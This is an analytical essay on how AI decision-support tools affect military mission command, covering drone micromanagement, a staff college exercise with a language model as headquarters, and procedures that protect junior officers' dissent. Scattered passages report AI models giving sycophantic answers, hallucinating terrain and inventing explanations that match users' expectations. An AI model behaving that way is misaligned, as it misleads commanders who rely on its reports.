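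One reason commanders delegate is that reports and orders take time to travel. Suppose a situation at the front has an even chance of changing in any half hour. If a report takes an hour to reach the general and his order takes an hour to come back, the chance that the order still fits the situation is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If the round trip takes three minutes, the chance is about 93 per cent. By this reasoning, digital networks should have made mission command unnecessary, and a writer in the Army's *Armor* magazine predicted in 1996 that it would end with "the last non-digital company command".

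Local knowledge is the other reason, and it still applies when the network is faster. In the Modern War Institute's *Drones Have Changed the Battlefield. They Have Not Solved the Command Problem*, Roger McDermott points out that an icon on a screen shows where a company is, but not whether its leader has slept in 48 hours or whether the soldiers trust their new replacements. The commander has to trust the company's leader to know such things and act on them, and the leader has to trust the commander to back him afterwards.

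### The commander who can watch a platoon

A brigade commander can now watch a platoon's fight on live drone video. Suppose an AI model calculates that the platoon could reach a hill ten minutes sooner by going left, and the commander radios this to the lieutenant. If the move works, it gives the commander a reason to call again and the lieutenant a reason to wait for the call. After a year of this, a lieutenant who spots a gap in the enemy's line may pause to see whether anyone above him has spotted it too. When the enemy jams the radio, he will have had little practice at deciding alone.

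Senior officers interfered from a distance long before they had video. McDermott describes how Aleksandr Svechin, commanding a Russian regiment in August 1915, was ordered by headquarters to stay forward and support a neighbouring corps. The order reached him hours after his withdrawal had begun, and his division then sent him what amounted to a reprimand. When Svechin confronted the division commander, he learned that the commander approved of his actions. The headquarters had written the rebuke mainly to protect itself in its dealings with another formation.

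American officers describe a similar problem with modern networks in papers that Air University's *Mission Command* summarises. Major Salvatore Corrado (2025) argues that senior leaders feel compelled to step in when they see a subordinate depart slightly from what they expected, and that constant oversight erodes trust and the habit of deciding. Captain Esther Yoon (2021) argues that linking every platform to one operations centre spreads responsibility across a large staff and makes individuals averse to risk. Both officers know the systems, but the summaries give no measurements.

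Ukraine offers better evidence of what commanders do with video. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, which draws on field research in 2025, describes Russian soldiers infiltrating in groups of two to five while a command post tracks them by drone and guides them to their positions. In Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops use drones as shepherds for infantry on Pokrovsk front*, a Ukrainian source says the quality of Russian infantry is so low that they can't do anything without drone support. In intercepted radio traffic, a wounded man is told to go forward.

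Remote control makes some sense for an army that barely trains its infantry, but soldiers who only follow directions don't learn to act without them. RUSI finds that Russia's heavy losses also limit the experience its units build up.

In better-trained Ukrainian units too, staff at the company command post normally watch the infantry move by drone video, so that they can coordinate the infantry with artillery, air defence and jamming. Without that coordination, a unit's own jammers can cut off its radios or bring down its drones. A commander can therefore watch a platoon without micromanaging it, and the company commander, who is one level up and knows the platoon, is better placed to watch it than a brigade commander.

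Drones and radios are enough to explain all of this. Nobody appears to have measured whether commanders intervene more often when a model recommends a move. An increase is plausible, though, because limited attention has probably kept commanders from interfering with many lieutenants. If a brigade has 36 platoons and its commander does nothing but watch them in turn, each gets 100 seconds an hour. Software that monitors all 36 and alerts him to the one going the wrong way would remove that limit. It could also indicate that the other 35 are fine, so that he leaves them alone.

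### Analysis that still works when the radio doesn't

AI can also help a unit that has lost contact with its superiors. "Edge AI" runs on equipment the unit carries instead of on a distant server. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that small units will use it to interpret their sensor data and to act within the commander's intent without waiting for directions. For example, a platoon leader who has lost his radio link could ask which of three crossings his vehicles can use, and get an answer that once had to come from an engineer at battalion headquarters.

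An essay in War on the Rocks argues for AI models that units control themselves. It contends that a military relying on vendors' remote models is centralising, whatever its doctrine, because an enemy can cut the link and a dispute with the vendor can take the model away before any fighting starts. Its example of such a dispute is the 2026 order for federal agencies to drop Anthropic's models. The author, who has worked on military cyber missions, runs dozens of AI agents in his basement on six graphics cards and a stack of small Mac computers. This setup, which he calls a hobby, shows that capable models can run on cheap hardware, but not that they would work in a vehicle with limited power under artillery fire.

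A model that is cut off also stops receiving updates. Twelve hours later it still has its maps and manuals, but its information about the enemy is twelve hours old, except for what the platoon has seen itself. The lieutenant has newer information than the model, which is a good reason to overrule it.

A platoon that carries the model may still not make its own decisions. If division headquarters chose the model, loaded the documents and wrote its instructions, the lieutenant may be taking the division's advice even without radio contact. Lieutenant Colonel Eric Steele suggests, in a 2020 paper summarised by Air University, that commanders could issue mission-type orders to robotic swarms as "pre-programmed mission profiles". A swarm may need such profiles, but they would leave a lieutenant very little to decide.

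### Where the optimists and the doubters disagree

Jensen and Kwon, a major general at Army headquarters, imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose commander uses drones, satellites and terrain models to find ground that protects the flank, and sends a platoon there. Algorithms then suggest engagement areas, where the platoon would concentrate its fire on the enemy. The platoon leaders refine the suggestions and give their own orders. Jensen and Kwon conclude that such tools add to mission command rather than replace it.

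In "Tolstoy's Complaint", an essay for the Modern War Institute, Captain Theo Lipsky makes the opposite point by imagining a commander who follows a model's advice and sets up an engagement area around terrain that doesn't exist. The title refers to Leo Tolstoy, an artillery officer in the Crimean War who later wrote about generals who saw patterns in battles where there were none. Tolstoy thought that many small causes decided a battle, and Lipsky argues that the people closest to the fighting are best placed to notice them. Lipsky would let AI forecast when a battalion needs fuel but give it only a small role in tactical planning.

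The optimistic case depends partly on how mission command is defined. Jensen and Kwon describe it as "centralized planning, decentralized execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* calls this definition rather empty, because even the Russian army leaves execution to the people at the front. Under the stricter definition, superiors set only the intent and subordinates make their own plans. In the 2028 story, the platoon leaders choose among options generated by somebody else's software, so whether they still have mission command depends on how freely they can reject all of them.

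Jensen and Kwon also assume that a soldier and a machine can share enough context for the machine to understand the soldier's stated intent. They propose building that context from data recorded in exercises and wargames. Boyd thought the German system worked because of what people left unstated. A captain who has trained with a colonel for a year may know that "hold the ridge" means "unless you are about to lose the company", though neither has ever said so. Recordings might capture some of this, but Jensen and Kwon report no test of it. Language models also had trouble with geography at the War College and Fort Polk, which is another reason for doubt, though newer models may do better.

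Lipsky mainly objects that a model used throughout the Army is "one mind", so every leader who consults it centralises command without noticing. Suppose ten lieutenants each have a 20 per cent chance of falling for an enemy decoy. If they judge independently, two will fall for it on average, and the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million. If they all follow one model with the same 20 per cent chance, the average is still two, but the decoy fools all ten one time in five. An enemy would much prefer the second case, because he can plan an attack around it. This example is extreme, and units that use different models or give them different information would share fewer errors.

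Lipsky also worries that a young lieutenant won't resist software that people describe as superintelligent. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar prediction about junior leaders under time pressure. Both rely on general research into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The national security professionals gave little weight to any advice, which suggests that experienced officers might resist this bias well enough, but a lieutenant in his first year has much less experience to help him judge the machine's output.

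Both sides also overstate mission command's success in the war in Ukraine. Lipsky says the war shows that decentralised command remains a virtue, and *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* cites observers who credit it for Ukraine's early tactical superiority. But the Kyiv Independent describes scandals over Ukrainian brigade commanders in late 2024 and repeated stories of "suicidal" orders passed down the chain. Ukraine's army seems to use both decentralised and top-down command, which makes it hard to credit either for the results.

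### Explaining a departure from the plan

Suppose the lieutenant in Jensen and Kwon's story reaches his position, finds that trees block the view of the track he is meant to cover, and wants to move 400 metres north. Under mission command, he has to tell his company commander what he has seen, what he will do instead and why it still protects the flank. He also has to warn the neighbouring platoon and the mortars, because their plans depend on him being where he was ordered to be. If software has already used his position to plan other units' fire, he may have more people to warn than he realises.

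The commander might ask why the software picked the original spot. The lieutenant probably doesn't know, and he shouldn't need to, because the trees are reason enough to change it. He has a harder time if he disagrees on a point of judgement, for example if he expects the enemy to avoid the track. Captain Nathanial Catt (2021), in another of the Air University papers, wants subordinates to be able to question a system about its conclusions. That would help the lieutenant find the assumption he disputes, provided the system gives the reasons it actually used.

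The amount of detail in AI-written orders may also be part of the problem. A staff writing by hand under time pressure has a practical reason to leave details to the platoon. A model can specify the position of every machine gun without adding to the staff's work, and the lieutenant then needs a reason to change each detail.

The software may log its recommendations, which would leave a record whenever a subordinate commander departs from one. Suppose he thinks his own position has a 70 per cent chance of working and the recommended one has 60 per cent. He expects 10 units of blame if he departs from the recommendation and fails, but only 4 if he follows it and fails, because he did what the system advised. His expected blame is 0.3 × 10 = 3 for departing and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for following, so he can expect less blame if he chooses the worse position. He would need to be 84 per cent sure of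 his own position for the expected blame to be equal.

These penalties are invented, and no study has measured how logged recommendations affect officers' careers. The difference could even be reversed. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* notes that people forgive human mistakes more readily than a machine's, so a commander might be angrier with a lieutenant who followed bad software than with one who made his own mistake. A log can also protect the lieutenant. If it shows that he reported the trees at 14.10 and moved at 14.15, nobody can claim later that he moved on a whim.

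Svechin's reprimand suggests that the danger depends on who reads the record. His division commander knew the circumstances and approved, but Svechin was still rebuked in writing. Likewise, a company commander may understand exactly why a lieutenant moved, while an investigator two years later may see only that the system recommended one position, the lieutenant chose another and three soldiers died.

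### A language model as the corps headquarters

The US Army's Command and General Staff College tried using a language model as the headquarters that gives the orders in a two-week exercise. Thad Weist, a retired lieutenant colonel who teaches there, describes it in *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Sixty-one students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division during a river crossing. The corps above them consisted of one medical service officer with little experience of targeting or planning intelligence collection.

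The officer used a model on the Vantage data platform. The model could draw on Army doctrine, the original corps order, and the division's slides and target lists. It sent the students daily updates on all three divisions in the corps, reports of damage to the enemy, and new problems. When the instructors had a neighbouring division fall 12 hours behind, the model produced two new questions for intelligence staff to answer about a possible gap between the units. It also reported new enemy rocket systems near the crossing sites and a mass migration that caused unrest behind the division.

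According to Weist, the students worked with what they received. The intelligence section focused on the areas where the model had placed the rockets. The staff coordinated fire across the boundaries with neighbouring divisions and developed recommendations for their commanders about the unrest. He doesn't mention any student questioning an instruction, asking for the reasoning behind it or refusing it, so the exercise doesn't show whether they would have deferred to a bad one.

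The intelligence and executive summaries rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years but averaged 20 with the model. They included guidance on moving air support between units and an updated commander's intent. Mission command relies on that intent more than on any other part of an order, and here a model was rewriting it for an officer who did not specialize in the fighting it described. Weist sees a benefit in one person being able to direct so many functions, but he also warns of products that are "voluminous but shallow" and of officers who accept them uncritically.

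The set-up also made it hard for the students to know better than their headquarters. A real division can report that the rockets aren't there, but in the exercise the rockets were near the crossing because the model had put them there. By the third day, after the instructors had fed the model its own summaries, it was projecting the enemy's moves five days ahead. Weist calls this the exercise's most significant discovery, but the model was partly predicting a scenario it had helped to write.

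Lipsky suggests a way to test what this exercise couldn't. Before the Second World War, George Marshall's instructors at the Infantry School gave students bad maps to simulate the confusion of combat. Lipsky wants the Army to give leaders models that hallucinate and grade the leaders on whether they notice. The college could plant one instruction that contradicts what the division's own scouts report, and record who objects and how long they take.

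### China and the officers it doesn't trust

China's leaders appear to want AI partly because they don't trust their officers to decide well. The Chinese military has long criticised itself in slogans such as the "Five Incapables", and Blasko notes that recent slogans question whether some leaders can command in combat. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of the military's AI-related procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, and concludes that the military sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) says China is also using AI to make up for its lack of combat experience.

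Probasco and colleagues note that such systems can also centralise command. One military request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The requests show what the military wanted to buy, often through small experimental contracts, but not what worked or what it adopted.

Purges have since removed many of these officers. CSIS's *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022 and another 65 officers missing or potentially purged.

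China's military officially rejects the idea that machines could replace commanders. On New Year's Eve 2024, PLA Daily said that AI should enhance human decision-makers and not replace them, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched PLA Daily by keyword and found that articles insisting on the commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of that rise came from the newspaper writing more about AI, as the share of its AI articles that made this point rose from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Lim also stresses that an official newspaper shows what the institution is willing to say, which may differ from what its officers believe.

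The plan has a weakness that anyone familiar with mission command would expect. Software that assesses a unit's readiness depends on the unit's own reports, and an officer who has watched his superiors disappear has a strong reason to report good news. Lim points out that the false reports then become data for the systems meant to correct for unreliable officers. Systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines, are much less exposed to this problem. PLA Daily often publishes articles about bad data, and increasingly about fabricated data, but Lim found none that connected either to the purges.

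US Army doctrine, by contrast, is to trust the lieutenant. The contrast isn't absolute, since *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* also cites Chinese military thinkers who want more local initiative. An American commander who uses AI to overrule his lieutenants would face a milder version of the Chinese problem. He still needs them to report the trees, the broken vehicles and the men who haven't slept, but they have less reason to report promptly if each report brings a call telling them what to do next.

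## Procedures that protect dissent

A commander can tell officers to keep reporting bad news, but they will probably wait to see what happens to the first one who does. Procedures can help by making disagreement routine. If every officer at a briefing has to name a weakness in the plan, the captain who names one isn't being difficult. The risk is that officers will name weaknesses only to meet the requirement, as staffs already do when they draft alternative plans they don't expect the commander to choose.

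### Three seniors, one junior and an AI

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put seniors, a junior and a language model in the same discussion. They recruited 96 Korean adults online, with an average age of 27 and two and a half years of work experience, and divided them into 24 groups. In each group, they randomly assigned three people to be seniors and one to be a junior. The researchers told the seniors to protect the company's stability and the junior to make bold choices, so the junior usually disagreed with the seniors at the start. They also told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluations, although everyone received the same amount.

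Each group held two 20-minute text discussions, one about whom to promote and one about which contractor to hire. GPT-4o took part in only one of the two, posting a message after every eight turns. In 12 groups, it wrote its own counterarguments, phrased as gentle questions. In the other 12, it did the same, but the junior could also privately send it objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel.

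The juniors' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| | No AI | AI writes counterarguments | AI also passes on the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable giving opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Felt they had influence | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

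Juniors were more satisfied when the AI argued against the majority, though no more comfortable giving their own opinions. When the AI passed on their objections, which was meant to protect them, they were less comfortable. The seniors often ignored the AI, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior whose argument the seniors had brushed aside couldn't defend it without revealing that it was his. Some juniors also found it hard to time their objections, because the AI spoke only every eight turns.

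These juniors typed about 709 characters, compared with 578 without AI, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The seniors in their groups also typed more, so those groups may simply have been more talkative.

The groups' decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues report one figure for all the discussions, so it doesn't show whether the counterarguments changed any decisions. The tasks had no right answer, so a group that overruled its junior didn't necessarily make a mistake.

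The participants were civilians who played assigned roles in an anonymous chat, and only 12 juniors used each version of the AI. The study measured psychological safety with one question. In a real headquarters, a captain has to keep working with the same major, which could make the captain more cautious than these juniors were. But the major also knows whether the captain is usually right, and may listen for that reason.

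The seniors' reaction seems to contradict the experiments in which people gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The advice in those experiments was a numerical estimate, whereas here the AI argued against a view the seniors had been told to hold. Some seniors also noticed that the AI changed its position as the group did. If officers behave the same way, software could strengthen a plan when it agrees with the seniors and be easy to dismiss when it doesn't.

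A captain who disagrees needs to say so in his own name, and somebody has to answer him. A headquarters shouldn't rely on a machine to object for him. Lee and colleagues suggest making every member reply briefly to a counterargument before the group decides, though they haven't tested this.

### Estimates before the AI's answer

An AI's answer can influence every section before anyone has thought about the question. To prevent this, each section officer can write down a recommendation, a confidence level and the main risk, and give them to the executive officer before anyone opens the tool. Officers can change their minds afterwards, but they have to say why.

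The hospital radiologists worked in roughly this order, forming an opinion before they looked at the software's result. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). According to its title, "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before they accept advice, can reduce overreliance on AI.

Writing an answer down first doesn't stop people from following AI advice, though. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, all the participants gave their own answer first, and many still abandoned a correct one when every AI advisor was wrong. The experiment also recorded participants' confidence before and after the advice. A staff that did the same could see, after twenty or thirty decisions, which officers usually shift towards the software's recommendation and, for questions that can be checked later, such as fuel use, whether they were right to.

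The commander should probably not write down an answer at this stage. Powerful people in the advice experiments gave little weight to advice they received after making an estimate, and a written preference would make it harder for him to back down. The section officers could become attached to their first answers too. And if AI has already sorted thousands of drone reports for the intelligence section, nobody's estimate is completely independent of the AI.

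### Letting juniors speak first

Someone who opposes a plan just after hearing three majors support it has to contradict all of them. The obvious remedy is for the lowest-ranking officer to speak first and the commander last. Members of British courts martial vote in order of seniority, starting with the most junior.

Nobody appears to have tested whether having junior officers speak first changes decisions in a headquarters. It adds almost no time if everyone was going to speak anyway, but it's easy to undermine. If a captain's section head, a major, has told him what to say, the commander hears the major's opinion twice. The speaking order also makes little difference if the commander announced his preferred plan the night before. Written estimates help because the executive officer can compare what the captain wrote the evening before with what he says at the briefing.

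In 1978 a United Airlines flight ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, after circling while the crew dealt with a landing gear problem. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to make the captain land. The crash helped lead to crew resource management, airline training that teaches junior crew to state a concern plainly and repeat it if necessary, and teaches captains to ask for concerns and respond to them.

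Research generally finds that this training improves attitudes and often behaviour in simulators. Its effect on accidents is much harder to measure, because accidents are rare and aircraft have also become safer. A headquarters could copy the method by having officers practise objecting in exercises with the commander present, so that the commander also practises responding, which a lecture on speaking up would not offer.

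### Neutral questions

To avoid a sycophantic answer from the AI, the officer writing the prompt leaves out the commander's opinion of the roads and asks it to "compare the two roads and list the conditions under which each would fail." A second officer reads the prompt before anyone runs it.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute support this step, since models gave far less sycophantic answers to questions than to assertions. Those tests didn't use military plans, and a neutral question can still leave out a good third option. Staffs also can't avoid the commander's views completely. As the Modern War Institute account notes, Army doctrine makes planning "commander driven", and the commander has to frame the problem and say what risks he will accept. The officers will often know which road he prefers even if the prompt leaves it out.

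The commander can ask people neutral questions too. If he asks "What is most likely to stop us at the bridge?", they can answer with information, without having to volunteer to oppose the plan as they would if he asked "Any objections?"

### Labels that say who checked

When officers merge human and machine findings in one document, as in the Israeli reports on targets, the commander can't judge them separately. To address a similar problem in US intelligence agencies, Intelligence Community Directive 203 has since 2007 required analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, express uncertainty and consider alternatives. A related directive covers source citations.

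U.S. Army (2024) guidance said users "should label" any document created wholly or partly with generative AI. The label applies to the whole document, so an order in which AI only corrected the spelling would carry the same label as one in which it estimated the enemy's strength. Once most documents carry the label, the commander will learn very little from it.

Even a conscientious label on AI use can be incomplete. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) ends with a note that humans wrote the report, used AI for spell checks and summarisation, and reviewed the results. This discloses more than most official documents do, but readers can't tell which passages the AI summarised.

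A commander needs labels on the few findings that could change his decision. For example, a slide could read: "The bridge carries 70 tonnes. AI summary of an old survey. Nobody has inspected the bridge since." He can read this in a few seconds and know what to ask. Labelling a finding only as "AI" could lead officers to trust it too much, or give them an excuse to ignore it, as Lee's seniors did.

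A rule that requires analysts to include an alternative can easily become a formality. An analyst can satisfy it with an alternative that nobody believes, and the report will still look balanced. A reviewer can test for this by asking what evidence would make the analyst choose the alternative. If the analyst can't name any, he probably hasn't considered it seriously.

### Prompts and discarded answers

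To keep an officer from showing only the one he likes of the AI's answers, a headquarters can have him decide in advance how many times to run the question. He then keeps every answer and puts the count on the slide, for example "north in two runs out of five", and the prompt in an annex.

Repeated prompting is often good practice. Captain Regina Ebell, a student in an Army staff college wargame, said the most valuable thing she learned was that "you don't just ask one question and accept the first answer", according to the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*. Her team refined its prompts to suit the staff's needs. A log of that work could look very similar to the log of an officer who kept prompting until he got an answer that supported his view. Officers should therefore note why they rejected each answer, to show whether it was poor or just unwelcome.

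Some of this record should already exist. U.S. Army (2025) guidance requires the owners of AI systems to capture records of user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content. The rule is mainly about record-keeping, privacy and freedom-of-information law. The records could help an investigator later, but they help a commander only if someone reads them before the commander decides.

The executive officer can't read every log, but he can check a few at random. If he checks one paper in five and recognises the problem whenever he sees it, an officer who hides unwelcome answers in ten papers has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping detection.

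Disclosing prompts can also discourage dissent. A captain who spends an evening looking for flaws in his major's plan may not want the major to read his prompts. A headquarters should therefore disclose only the prompts behind claims that officers bring to the briefing and keep the rest private, even though the system stores them.

### A person who can defend each claim

A commander who doubts an AI-supported claim needs someone to ask. Before the briefing, the executive officer can pick the claims the decision depends on and assign an officer to each. That officer has to explain where the claim came from and what would make it wrong. If the officer can't, the claim stays on the slide, marked as unverified.

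The officer can't rely on the model's own explanation of its claim. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), a report from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that the reasons a language model makes up tend to match what its users expect, and cites research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. The officer therefore has to check the claim another way, such as by reading the original survey or phoning the engineers.

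In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose a similar rule for the use of force. They want the Pentagon to make one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement in which AI generated targets or recommended lethal force, and to keep readable logs of the system's reasoning. They argue that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that only advises. Naming that person before the briefing gives them a chance to find a mistake, instead of mainly helping to assign blame after a strike.

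This procedure fails if the named officer has too many claims to check, because he will sign without reading them. With only three claims, three officers can check one each. Junior officers could also become scapegoats for figures their seniors favoured, so the officer who wants to use a claim should normally defend it himself, whatever his rank.

### Official objectors

Some organisations give one person or team the job of disagreeing. After being surprised by the 1973 war, Israel's military intelligence directorate set up a devil's-advocate office, whose officers write papers challenging the directorate's assessments and can send them directly to senior leaders. The office still existed when Hamas surprised the army in 2023, so having an official objector isn't enough to prevent surprise. The attack alone doesn't show whether the office failed to object or its readers ignored its objections.

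Lee and colleagues review earlier research on appointed devil's advocates and list three weaknesses. The advocate often doesn't believe the objection, risks becoming an outcast if he challenges powerful people, and can't accurately represent doubts that others haven't voiced. Other staff can also dismiss him because disagreeing is his job. A captain who sincerely expects a bridge to fail is harder to dismiss, and may know something the advocate doesn't.

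Armed forces also use red teams, groups that attack a plan from the enemy's point of view or question its assumptions. The best-known example of a red team being restricted is Millennium Challenge, a huge American war game in 2002. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing the enemy commander, used a surprise attack to sink much of the simulated American fleet. The organisers restored the ships and later restricted what his side could do, and he gave up command in protest. Restoring the ships was reasonable because thousands of people still had training to complete, but limiting the enemy's choices made an American victory much weaker evidence that the American plan was good.

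A red team is therefore most useful early, while the plan is still easy to change, and it needs a reply from someone who can change the plan. A language model can produce red-team questions in seconds, so a small headquarters no longer has to set aside three officers to write them. In Lee's experiment, though, seniors felt free to ignore such questions. The executive officer could choose two that the staff can check and assign each to an officer.

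### A written objection with a way past the boss

In a fast planning cycle, an officer could write a nonconcurrence as a single paragraph, stating what he expects to go wrong, why, and what sign would show that he is right. He would give it to his section head and send a copy to the executive officer. If the executive officer endorsed the plan, he should send the copy directly to the commander, who would write one line in reply.

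The State Department created a dissent channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats could use it to send objections to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff, which had to respond, and the rules prohibited retaliation.

In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse and to urge a faster evacuation. The warning reached the Secretary of State, but by then there was little time left to act on it. The government fell on 15 August, while thousands of people were still waiting for flights.

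In 2017 about a thousand diplomats signed a dissent message against President Trump's travel ban, and the White House press secretary said publicly that they should "either get with the program or they can go". A rule against retaliation can't reassure diplomats much after that, and a brigade commander could undo the same rule with one sarcastic remark.

An objection can be useful even if the commander rejects it, as long as it names a warning sign. Suppose a captain writes that cracks in a bridge's supports would mean the brigade must turn south. The commander can reject the objection and still tell the lead company to look for cracks. If the captain writes only "nonconcur, excessive risk," the entry protects the captain's reputation but gives the lead company nothing to look for.

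Some officers will file objections to get that protection. A commander who gets five nonconcurrences before every operation will stop reading them. The commander could ask officers to record one only if they would choose a different plan.

### Responsible-AI officers

CSET proposes that military units appoint responsible-AI officers, modelled on their safety officers, to teach colleagues about AI, pass on new guidance, report incidents and help reduce risks. The full report recommends that these officers document harms, as safety officers often do by making the first report of an accident, and that the military keep their reports in a searchable central repository.

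The British military has begun something similar at a higher level. The UK Ministry of Defence lists 17 organisations that have nominated a senior responsible-AI officer, including the Army, Navy and Air Force. Each submits an annual statement backed by evidence. The ministry describes the job as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical", so these officers won't be checking a brigade's briefings.

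The ministry also calls it "a model for success" to have working-level officers with a clear route for raising problems to senior officers. It bases this on early examples but gives no results for them. It also notes that CSET recommended the same approach, though CSET hadn't tested it.

These officers could make it easier to report a tool's errors, such as invented grid references or bridges repeatedly put in the wrong place. They would do less for a captain who thinks the plan is bad, because the job as CSET describes it doesn't include challenging a plan. If the captain sees a polished AI estimate and stays silent, there is also no incident to report.

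A headquarters could add two small tasks to one officer's duties, collecting the written estimates before anyone opens the tool and checking a sample of the logs. The officer would need some independence from the people whose logs he checks. If the operations officer writes his evaluation, he has a reason to overlook answers the operations section discarded. If the unit gives the job to whoever is keenest on AI, he may promote the tools he is supposed to watch.

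CSET also wants leaders to certify regularly that a unit can use its software to carry out the commander's intent. Lipsky's proposed exercise with a model that hallucinates could be part of the certification. It would test dissent as well as technical skill if graders recorded who spoke up.

### What existing rules require

The American rules mostly cover labels, records and checking. Under the Army's 2024 guidance, users were to "distrust and verify all outputs" and were responsible for products and decisions made with AI's help. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5400.19* (2025) requires staff to verify that official information is appropriate before releasing it through public affairs channels, but it doesn't cover a staff's estimates for its commander.

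Army doctrine writers have a stricter standard. Creed, an Army official quoted by Lawrence in DefenseScoop, said that humans "will review every line of what an LLM produces for accuracy", but that this works only if the reviewers know their work well. Doctrine writers also usually have more time than a brigade staff that needs an order by morning.

None of this requires juniors to speak first or officers to write an estimate before they consult the software. Some units may already do both under their own standing procedures. Others can add these steps without waiting for the Pentagon, since the Army has encouraged its commands to develop their own processes for weighing the risks and benefits of generative AI (ExecutiveGov, 2024).

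### One decision briefing

Suppose a brigade must move in 24 hours, and its headquarters has set aside eight of those hours to plan the move and choose between the northern and southern roads. The procedure below combines written estimates and neutral questions, which have at least indirect experimental support, with steps that take little effort but are mostly untested. It doesn't use AI to speak for the junior officers. The times are estimates.

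| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone opens the tool | Five section officers each write down a road, a confidence level and the main risk | 5 minutes |
| Prompting | The plans officer writes a neutral question, a second officer checks it, and they run it five times | 10 minutes |
| Checking | Three officers each check one claim on which the decision depends | 30 minutes |
| Briefing | The five section officers speak for two minutes each, lowest rank first | 10 minutes |
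| Before the decision | The commander answers each objection | 5 minutes |
| After the decision | Anyone who would still choose the other road records why | 5 minutes |

In the evening, three officers choose the northern road, while the supply officer and the engineer captain choose the southern one. The tool then recommends the northern road in four runs out of five, partly on the grounds that the bridge there can carry the brigade's heaviest vehicles. The operations officer wants to use that claim, so he has to check it. He finds that the figure comes from a survey made before last spring's flood, and the slide now includes this caveat.

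At the briefing, the engineer captain speaks first and says he chose the southern road because of the bridge and hasn't changed his mind. The supply officer has switched to the northern road, and the commander asks why. If the supply officer found a mistake in her fuel estimate, that is new evidence for going north. If she switched because the tool and the operations officer both seemed confident, the commander shouldn't count her as another independent vote.

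The commander chooses the northern road because he thinks speed matters more. In response to the captain's objection, he sends engineers ahead to inspect the bridge and holds the heavy vehicles at a junction where they can still turn south. The captain records that he would have gone south and lists the bridge damage that should make the column turn south. The lead company gets that list with its orders.

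The procedure takes 65 minutes, or about 14 per cent of the headquarters' eight hours. It uses a little over four person-hours, including the commander's and executive officer's time at the briefing, but the officers would have spent some of that time speaking and checking figures anyway. At Fort Polk, the brigade went from a spoken plan to a first draft order in 50 minutes, so these checks could take longer than the drafting.

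If the staff has only 15 minutes, it can spend five on the written estimates, five on checking the bridge claim and five on hearing each section officer for a minute. The operations officer may not find the old survey in five minutes, but he can at least tell the commander that nobody has checked the bridge.
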